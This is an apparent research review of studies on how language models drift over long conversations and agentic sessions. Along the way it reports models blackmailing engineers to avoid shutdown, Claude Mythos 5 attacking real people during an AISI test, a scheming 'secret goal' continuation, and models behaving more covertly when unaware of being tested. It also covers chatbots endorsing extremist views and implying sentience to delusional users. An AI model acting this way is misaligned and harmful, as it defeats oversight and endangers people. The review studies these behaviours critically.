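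A rough calculation gives similar results for a more realistic model. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65 percent of the variation in position, the rest is random, and nothing carries over from earlier turns. If successive messages were unrelated, R² for the movement would be about 0.33. If their effects had a correlation of 0.55, which is plausible when a conversation stays on one subject, R² would be about 0.10. A model without momentum could therefore produce the figure that Lu and colleagues found. A model with some momentum could too, so the low R² does not establish whether there is momentum.

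The high R² for position is more informative, but it has two weaknesses. Some of it probably reflects the difference between coding questions and emotional ones, rather than anything that happens during a conversation. Also, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the user's messages depend on the conversation, so the latest message carries information about earlier turns. For example, a user whose chatbot has just hinted that it might be conscious will reply differently from one who received a cautious answer.

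A conversation could therefore have momentum even if the model has none of its own. A slightly odd answer might encourage the user to write a more intense message, which moves the model further and leads to an even odder answer. From the outside, this would look like a process that happens in stages. But the user would hold part of the memory, and a sudden switch to debugging code might end the process.

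In one case study, Qwen played a broker who helped with insider trading, and it started far from its default persona. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for practical explanations brought it back. After enough of these requests, its position returned to the normal range. It had consistently given unethical advice earlier in the conversation, but it now refused half the time when asked about obtaining a fake passport. This is evidence against a one-way process, though the return may have been incomplete, since Qwen still helped half the time.

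A better test would send the same message to a model after different conversations and measure whether its position on the Assistant Axis differs. Lu and colleagues did not do this. Other researchers have run tests closer to this one, but they measured behaviour, such as refusals, instead.

### How much earlier behaviour carries over

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model tends to repeat what it did on the previous turn. The researchers gave three open models long series of questions and recorded when they refused, stated false facts, or were sycophantic (told users what they seemed to want to hear). Each series began with one scripted example answer. The models then wrote their own answers, which stayed in the context.

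For refusals, the team's measure adds the probability that a model refuses after refusing to the probability that it answers after answering. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70 percent of requests regardless of the previous turn scores 0.7 + 0.3. If the model always repeats its previous choice, the sum is 2. On one set of unsafe requests, models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and answered 67 percent of the time after an answer, for a sum of 1.57.

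| Behaviour and test | Similar questions in a row | Unrelated questions in a row | Same question, different history (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| False facts, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
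| False facts, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Refusal has by far the highest scores in the first column, where the team ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before. When they shuffled the questions, most of the effect disappeared. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover needs a coherent conversation.

Similarity between consecutive requests could explain much of this pattern more simply. If two dangerous requests in a row are similar, a model will probably refuse both, even if the first has no effect on its response to the second. Shuffling removes this similarity, so the scores would fall whether or not any behaviour carried over. The last column controls for this by comparing answers to the same question after different histories. Most of its scores are only slightly above 1, and refusal no longer stands out. These scores come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and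 only from questions it answered in both ways, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the other columns. But they suggest that real carryover is much weaker than the first column implies.

Even at face value, this carryover fades quickly. On the first set of unsafe requests, the model is 57 percentage points more likely to refuse if it refused on the previous turn than if it answered. If only the latest turn matters directly, the difference falls to about 32 points after two turns (0.57²) and 6 points after five (0.57⁵). Simhi and colleagues found that turns two or three steps back still had a small direct influence, so the real decline may be somewhat slower. A lasting change would need something to keep renewing the effect.

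The researchers also compared average activations when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. Behaviours with a larger angle between the two averages seemed to persist more, with a correlation of 0.78. The researchers describe this as a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for a model to leave its current state. However, when they shuffled the questions, the persistence almost disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle is therefore not enough to make a behaviour persist, though it may make the behaviour easier to recognise inside the model.

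The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely predicts a model's position. Simhi and colleagues found strong persistence mainly when the latest message resembled the one before, and in that case the latest message alone would keep the model's position similar. The weaker persistence that remains when the question is held fixed could easily be part of the 23 to 47 percent of variation in position that the latest message does not predict.

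### Copying earlier answers or being committed to them

The weak carryover could still resemble the way Milgram's volunteers seemed bound by the shocks they had already given. The most direct way to study how a model's earlier answers affect it is to remove them. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

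Although the average effect is small, a single earlier answer can sometimes have a large effect. In 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, the team replaced one earlier answer at a time and let the model continue. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64 percent of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements must be luck, because the team had chosen failures and tried about six replacements in each conversation. But when the team reran some of the Qwen3-14B conversations without changing anything, this helped less than replacing an answer.

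These were tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarizing, so the results may not apply to values. The results can also be explained without assuming that the model was committed to its earlier answers. In one example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for code to group data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its old code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the old answer in the context, the model wrote the code correctly. It is hard to see this as self-justification, since the model had no position to defend.

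*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely mechanism for such copying. When a model works on a task over many turns, it attends strongly to its own previous responses and imitates them as if they were worked examples. This fits the Bayesian account, in which every earlier answer is evidence about what kind of answer should come next.

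A study of Gemma 3 27B's activations gives stronger evidence against commitment. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones. They then gave the model an existing conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, presented as if Gemma had written the AI's side. For questions about consciousness, the direction reversed and marked as false the answers it had marked as true. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 86 to 36 percent, compared with a drop from 99 to 95 percent on general science questions.

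The reversal was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation, so producing the words made little difference. In another test, the researchers used a script in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, and Gemma's activations switched with each change of speaker. A person who had become committed to one side by arguing for it would probably not change sides with every speech. Science fiction stories, which did not require the model to play a part, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model was playing roles and its underlying beliefs had not changed.

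Their replayed conversations do not fully rule out an effect of authorship, because the words always appeared as the model's own. When Liu and colleagues varied who seemed to have written harmful answers, the change affected Grok but had little effect on Gemini. Ko and Geiping also cite 2025 research by Lehr and colleagues in which writing something shifted the attitudes a model later expressed, much as in human dissonance experiments. Copying and role-play explain most of the carryover in the studies of activations and tasks, but some models may also respond differently to words that appear to be their own.

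The reversal in Gemma is also a reason to be cautious about the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues defined the axis using answers to single questions, then used it to track conversations of up to 15 turns, which assumes that the direction keeps its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations in a fixed direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. The Assistant Axis may be more stable, since capping activations along it improved the models' answers even late in the troubled conversations. But a falling projection onto the axis is more convincing evidence of drift when the model's behaviour also changes.

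## Agents under poor working conditions, and the notes they leave

Most theories of how people radicalize include grievance, but none of the experiments described so far exposed models to anything like it. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) came closer by giving AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, tedious work under an unreasonable manager and then asking about their politics. They also tested whether agents could pass a change in attitude to later agents through written notes.

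### Grinding work and a political survey

Each agent played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarize a technical document according to strict rules. The team ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds in which the manager rejected adequate work without explaining why |
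| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system |
| Manager's tone | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The team tested all 32 combinations (2 × 4 × 2 × 2), with an average of 115 sessions each. It could therefore compare all the sessions of grinding work with all the sessions of easy work, and differences in pay, tone and stakes would roughly cancel out.

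Afterwards, the agents rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, labour unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience. The prompts contained no arguments for an ideology.

Agents that had done grinding work expressed less faith in the system. The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, and was largest for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Sonnet also became more critical of inequality and more supportive of redistribution, unions and fair treatment of AI models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini did not. Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three, which may have left it more room to shift. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy"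 were the words that most distinguished the agents that had done grinding work, though both words may still have been rare.

Differences in pay and in how the manager treated the agents had little effect. ThePrint, an Indian news site, overstated the result when it reported that mistreated agents "turned to Marxism". A rude manager and pay decided by a coin flip are also mistreatment, yet agents under those conditions had nearly the same attitudes as agents with a polite manager and equal pay.

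### A small shift with a large effect size

Imas and colleagues also report the result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest value was −0.6, for Sonnet, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. An invented example shows how this can fit with a shift of at most 5 percent of the scale. Suppose Sonnet's faith in the system averages 5.0 after easy work and 4.7 after grinding work, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

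d = (4.7 − 5.0) / 0.5 = −0.6

If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 73 percent of the grinding sessions fall below the easy-work average, compared with 50 percent if the work had no effect. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, as it might be in a survey of people with very different politics, the same shift of 0.3 points would give a d of only −0.2. The effect on Sonnet therefore looks large partly because its answers vary so little from session to session. Its size doesn't show that grinding work affects Sonnet more than an openly persuasive chatbot affects voters, whose opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

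Sonnet's shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The team ran the experiment three times with Sonnet and once with each of the other models. If the five runs were equally large, Sonnet had about 1,100 sessions of grinding work and another 1,100 of easy work, so the standard error of d is about 0.04.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The agents with grinding work received more rejections, but they also did more rounds, received vaguer feedback and had more text in their context when they answered the survey. A better comparison would include agents that went through five or six equally tedious rounds with a good reason for each. Without such a group, the cause could be unfairness, repetition or a longer session. The easy work could also account for part of the gap, since quick approval might raise an agent's faith in the system above its clean baseline.

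Pay is a cleaner test of grievance because the work stays the same and only the fairness of the pay changes. Pay had a weak effect, which counts against the idea that unfair treatment drives the shift. However, the agents learned about their pay in a single announcement after the task, while the rejections went on for several rounds. If each event in the context counts as evidence, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, six rejections should have more influence than one announcement. This explanation works less well for the manager's tone, which probably affected every message.

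### What the next agent reads

A new session would normally erase the effect of the work, because the work does not change the model's weights. But many agents save what they learn in files for later sessions. In a follow-up experiment with 320 sessions, Imas and colleagues asked agents to write a short note to a future instance of themselves about "the most important things you noticed, learned, or realized". They gave the notes to new agents and assigned them all easy work. On average, agents whose predecessors had done grinding work still expressed more radical attitudes.

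The notes rarely mentioned politics, but almost all described the working conditions. In one, Gemini warned its successor about arbitrary rules and told it to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Gemini also advised it to look for ways to be heard and, if there were none, to carry out the task as given. A company that searched its agents' notes for political language would probably have found nothing wrong with this one.

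Notes are therefore an important way for attitudes to spread, even though they are only text. A single note can influence many later sessions, including ones unrelated to the session that produced it. People are unlikely to check these files closely because agents write them for other agents. Strict filtering could also remove the practical lessons that make the files useful. If a company later trained a model on such sessions, the attitudes could reach the model's weights.

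How far a shift spreads from agent to agent depends on how much of it each note passes on. In an invented example, grinding work shifts an agent's attitude by 0.30 points, and each note passes on half of its author's shift. If all the successors get easy work, the shift falls to 0.15 points, then 0.08, then 0.04. If every successor also gets grinding work, each adds another 0.30 points, and the shift grows to 0.45, then 0.53, and levels off at 0.60. The attitudes would become steadily more extreme only if each note passed on the whole shift or more. The follow-up tested a single handover, so nobody knows which of these patterns is realistic.

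Imas and colleagues call the follow-up preliminary because of its size. Even if all 320 sessions were successors, divided equally between the two kinds of note, the standard error of d would be about 0.11. For any one of the three models, it would be about 0.19, so an effect of −0.3 could easily be chance. The follow-up may be large enough to show that some effect carries over on average, but not how large the effect is or which models it occurs in.

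The request for a note also encouraged the agents to reflect on their experience. A file of practical tips about the summarizing rules might have passed on much less of their attitudes. It is also unclear whether the successors adopted those attitudes or just reacted to reading a complaint. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that the same note came from a human worker or an unrelated AI system. If the stated source makes no difference, the change in the successors is an ordinary effect of reading the note.

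### The familiar story of the exploited worker

The agents may have been continuing a familiar story, without any change in their politics. The prompts supply most of its elements, including a worker with a letter for a name, a manager nobody can please and colleagues who may earn more for the same work. The agents are then asked about unions and whether society is fair. Novels, memoirs and internet forums contain many such stories, and a model trained on them can predict what Worker C would say next. Even the letter to a future worker is a familiar scene. A reader's comment below the post adds that class consciousness in people depends on material interests, a body and economic dependence, none of which the agents have.

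Imas and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the agents as role-playing "in a sense" and suggest that grinding work brings out personas resembling people who do such work. They do not claim that the agents are conscious or that their radicalization is equivalent to a person's.

Anthropic had just published a more detailed version of this idea. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that an AI assistant's behaviour depends largely on the traits of its default persona, called the Assistant. In one example, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI turning against people. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training had given Claude this goal. The opening words cued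 Claude to play a scheming AI, and it filled in the usual details, much as Worker C may have filled in the usual opinions.

They also discuss the possibility that a model continues a whole story and not just a character. A story might begin with a helpful assistant and end with its corruption, like that of the main character in *Breaking Bad*, even if the assistant never intended this. Stories about endlessly rejected work usually lead to rebellion. On this view, an agent whose work keeps being rejected could become more rebellious as the session goes on because it is continuing that kind of story.

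The weak effects of pay and tone are also a problem for this explanation. Rude managers, unfair wages and threats of dismissal are at least as common in stories about exploited workers as pointless revisions are. If the agents had simply recognized the story, adding these elements should have made their answers noticeably more radical. Role-play remains the most plausible explanation, but nobody predicted which parts of the story would matter.

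### A role can still affect decisions

An agent playing a resentful worker might treat people differently from one playing a contented assistant. Imas and colleagues give the examples of agents that decide insurance claims or select job applicants. The persona selection model, as described by Marks and colleagues, supports this concern. They write that if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial labour without its consent, the AI model may portray it as resentful, which could lead it to sabotage its developer's work. For this reason, they recommend that developers treat the Assistant well, whether or not it has any experiences, but they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains.

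Other experiments show that models can act badly in scenarios that resemble fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced invented ethical dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

In a more worrying, real incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agent that believes it is acting in a fiction can therefore still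 cause real harm.

This evidence does not show that grinding work makes agents behave worse. Imas and colleagues measured only opinions and texts, and planned to study shirking and sabotage later. Models often don't act in line with their stated beliefs, so a shift of 0.3 points on a survey is weak evidence about how the same agent would handle an insurance claim.

Several experiments could help distinguish role-play from a changed disposition. In the simplest, the software would tell the agent after the last rejection that its job as Worker C is over, then give it an unrelated task that involves no workers or managers, such as ranking loan applications. If the agent's decisions still differed from those of agents given easy work, role-play would be a poor explanation.

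Another experiment would keep the same events but tell the agent at the start that the manager is a program that rejects the first five drafts to test the software. The work would be just as repetitive, but nobody would be exploiting the agent. Attitudes that depend on a story of exploitation should then return to normal, while any effect of repetition or length should remain. Researchers could also argue against the agent's new opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues found that characters created by a prompt usually gave up their outdated beliefs when challenged, so opinions that survived a challenge would suggest something firmer than a role.

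Marks and colleagues tested whether a model shows preferences when the Assistant is not speaking. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had the model continue the message from where the user announces the result. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before its assistant training, the model had typically given the two results about equal probability, so training had created a preference that showed even when the model was writing the user's words. Nobody has reported what Sonnet would write if the coin decided between another job for the manager and a job elsewhere. If agents answered differently after grinding work than after easy work, the difference would be hard to dismiss as the model speaking as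 Worker C.

### Agents that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that agents behave as they would in ordinary use, and this is becoming less likely. Imas and colleagues saw clear signs in some of the agents' writing that the agents knew they were in a study. Newer models seem more suspicious. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

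A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

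The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on that question. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. In this experiment, suspicion of being tested made the model look safer than it was.

An agent that suspects its attitudes are being studied might hide its complaints to seem well behaved. Or it might guess that the researchers are interested in exploited workers and give them the radical answers they seem to expect, as people in psychology experiments sometimes do.

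Agents whose work is rejected may be more likely to suspect a test, since a manager who rejects good work six times without a reason looks more like part of an experiment than one who accepts it. Equal suspicion in both groups would largely cancel out of the comparison, but unequal suspicion could bias it. To check this, researchers could count how often agents in each group mention a test and compare only the sessions without such remarks. That would miss suspicion the agents never put into words. Inserting or removing the suspicious reasoning, as in the FAR.AI talk, would be more reliable.

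Artificial scenarios are less informative when models can recognize them, as *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, points out. But after investigating Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an agent's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### Whether agents keep an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Research on it measures what agents do, which avoids some of the problems of attitude surveys. In *Technical Report*, a 2025 study by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, models managed a simulated investment fund. Their instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the other goal but contained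 no instruction to change.

The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimize emissions. Telling them to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one reduced drift considerably.

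In a harder version, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their main one. Longer temporary phases led to more drift. Much of the drift was inaction, since agents more often failed to sell the old stocks than bought new ones of the wrong kind. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction after 64 quarters. The goals the models stated at the end mostly matched their behaviour, unlike many of the stated beliefs in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

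Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so context length was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, agents failed to return to their task more often as the number of random replies grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, but most of the correlations between this failure and the original drift were not statistically significant.

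Goal drift is also different from a change of values. Arike and colleagues found that messages meant to draw an agent away from its goal worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by explaining that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent that gives in to such an appeal may be acting on values from its training and neglecting a goal from its prompt. It could be moving back towards its default, like the models whose assigned characters faded in long conversations. All the goals in the study came from prompts, so it provides little evidence about how stable trained values are.

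### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted away from maximizing profits, while the newer models showed almost no drift.

The result changed when Menon and colleagues gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, then let them continue for ten quarters. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift and usually made it worse. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude often identified the right goal without fully following it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed it consistently. After a longer history that included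 a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

The trading agents resemble the successors that read notes about grinding work, since agents in both cases probably would not have acted as they did with an empty context. However, the trading agents inherited a full record of another agent's actions, while Worker C's successors read two or three paragraphs about an experience. The trading result is stronger evidence that inherited text matters in practice, because it concerns behaviour. But the main takeover test used the history of just one GPT-4o mini run, with ten repetitions for each model, and some models' results varied a lot between repetitions.

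An agent's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, models spent 15 quarters maximizing profits, and the researchers then rewrote the original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models and the version of Claude that reasoned first switched at once. Menon and colleagues had suspected that models might be especially influenced by their own words. But they did not test the models with the same history written by another author, so it is unclear whether the models that kept pursuing profits were committed to that goal or copying their earlier behavior. Some agents may also have missed the new goal, since nothing in the conversation announced it.

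Some apparent drift also comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not fully follow its goal until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A model's general obedience to its original instructions poorly predicted how much it would drift. Qwen followed those instructions better than most models when a user directly contradicted them, but it was among the models that drifted most after a takeover.

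Inherited drift was weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. Agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. A drift score of zero therefore means that an agent followed the insurance rule even when it made a critically ill patient wait. In the pressure test, only Qwen still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models' own values may also have played a part.

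## What has been observed in deployed systems

Researchers invented the factories, investment funds and hospital queues in these experiments, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Records of real use reduce this problem but give researchers less control over what a model reads. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) regained some control by asking controlled questions in the middle of real work. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the sessions were software projects, and the longest contained 2,484 user messages.

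### Questions put to copies of real work sessions

At chosen points in a session, the team copied the context, told the model to set the work aside and asked one short, unrelated question. They then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns.

The main test used five questions about the model as a programmer, such as its favourite programming language and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Another model, which was not told which context had come before, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard AI assistant. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it had no favourites "in the way humans do", which scored 3. Midway through a real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored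 0.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organizations on one session of 1,242 user messages, testing almost all the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by an average of 0.83 points, while one small Cohere model's score rose by 0.15. Neither a model's maker nor whether it reasoned before answering predicted the size of the shift. Answers to simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, barely shifted, so the models had not just become worse at answering.

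Claude Opus 4.1 appeared not to shift, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its score had little room to fall. It did change on another measure. When the model was told to output a single command with no introduction, its typical answer was seven to ten times as long after real work as after filler.

A closer look at the start of the session shows how quickly the shift appears. Each step is one message from the user or the agent, and the margin of error is roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points either way:

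| Drop in score after this many steps | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

In the three models that shifted, most of the change had happened by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. These measurements used a fixed window of text, so the model had no more to read at later points, which makes the lack of growth less surprising. The team also ran a more informative check with complete histories, in which the shift changed by 0.01 points from start to end (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.18). This rules out a large build-up but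 not a small one.

### Why this does not look like a staged process

Two further comparisons are stronger evidence against stages. Ding and colleagues shuffled the contents of sessions and, separately, replaced a session with one from an unrelated project. The shift was almost the same as the original in both cases, with differences of 0.02 and 0.01 points that could easily be chance. In Moghaddam's staircase, by contrast, the order of events is essential, and even the theories without a fixed order depend on a person's own history, such as a humiliation or a friend in the movement.

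In-context learning explains this better. In any real coding session, an agent makes many choices and states them plainly, and a model that continues the transcript may copy that style. Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much shift as Codex sessions in the same model, so the style of the transcript probably matters. Most of the 23 models were given a transcript written by a Claude model, and nobody has tested whether all of them shift as much after their own sessions.

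Compaction did not reliably remove the shift. Over 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range that the team had chosen in advance as negligible. This does not establish that the summaries carried the shift, because new work could have produced it again in the session used for the 23 models. The shift can appear within 25 steps, and the measurement in that session came 100 steps after each compaction.

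### A changed manner of speaking

A model that names Python without a disclaimer is talking about itself differently, which is only weak evidence that its values have changed. None of the 25 questions in the full test asked for a moral or political judgement or offered a choice with consequences. In six models that shifted, answers to questions about identity, such as "Are you a person?", moved by only 0.09 points on average, compared with about 0.6 for questions about coding or the relationship with the user.

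The measured size of the shift depends on which model judges it. With the main judge, Sonnet 5's average drop over the 57 sessions was 0.17 points. Judges from five model families put the average drop between −0.12 and 0.17, with a combined estimate of 0.04, about 1 percent of the scale. The judges' scores consistently showed larger shifts in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

How a model speaks also seems to be separate from its position on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues' internal measure of a model's default persona. When Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of one open model, Qwen 3 32B, back towards the assistant end, the internal position recovered, but the answers did not sound more like an assistant. They tested only one layer of one model, so the result does not contradict Lu and colleagues' success in reducing harmful answers.

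Ding and colleagues restored the usual manner with a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrated a one-line command. Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 and was still near the top of the scale about 100 messages later.

The reminder more or less dictates the answer to a question about favourite languages, so this result is weak evidence of recovery. The reminder raised Opus 4.1 to 2.77, far above the 0.88 the model had scored after filler, so it gave the model a new manner instead of returning it to its baseline. A scripted exchange with the same structure, but about converting units, raised Sonnet 5 to 2.00, about a third of the reminder's effect. On tests of strict output formats, the reminder raised the pass rate from 82 to 90 percent, and the exchange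 about units raised it to 89 percent. The reminder restored disclaimers and tidy formatting, but there is no sign that it repaired any value.

### Long chats about extremism

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, tested topics where a shift would matter more. For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), two analysts held 180 conversations of up to ten prompts each with ten chatbots. They posed as users interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, and scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). The nine mainstream systems averaged 1.6 on the first reply and 2.1 on the tenth.

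The change varied widely between chatbots. The score for Nomi, an AI companion app, rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it rejected extremist claims at first but had adopted them by the tenth reply. Replika, another companion app, rose by 0.8, ChatGPT by 0.3 and Grok by 0.1. Arya, the chatbot of the far-right platform Gab, stayed the same because it was already extreme at the start, with an average of 4.2, so a chatbot can be dangerous without having drifted.

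Claude also showed no change, but its average score of 1.1 could hardly have fallen, since the scale starts at 1. Dukić and colleagues describe it as the only model that consistently de-escalated the conversation, for example by suggesting constructive action and a talk with someone the user trusted.

The rise in the other systems has several possible causes. The analysts fixed only the first two prompts of each conversation. They chose the rest as they went and pressed harder when a reply endorsed a harmful idea or contradicted itself, so later questions may have been better at exposing weaknesses. More extreme prompts alone do not seem to explain the rise, because conversations with a user who was already considering harmful action averaged 1.7, while those with a merely curious user averaged 1.8. For the companion apps, the analysts also set up characters who were "edgy" and "judgement-free",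 and Nomi may have followed its character more closely as the chat went on. Sending each tenth prompt to the same system in a new chat would show how much the preceding conversation contributed.

In ISD's data, when a mainstream system uncritically endorsed the user's view, its next reply did so again 39 percent of the time, about twice the overall rate of 20 percent. Most of this difference arises because the figures combine systems with very different rates of endorsement, rather than because one endorsement made the next more likely. Nomi uncritically endorsed the user's view in 49 percent of its replies and Replika in 42 percent, while Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok did so in 3 to 7 percent. With rates this different, about 32 percent of endorsements would be followed by another even if no system's previous reply had any influence.

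### Delusional spirals in real chat logs

The most detailed records of long private use come from 19 users who reported that it harmed them psychologically. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from their chats. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed that their chatbot had become conscious, and others that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. Where the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

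Moore and colleagues labeled the messages with a language model, which agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21 percent of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. Romantic messages also tended to come before long stretches of conversation. The researchers point out that such messages could cause long conversations or result from them.

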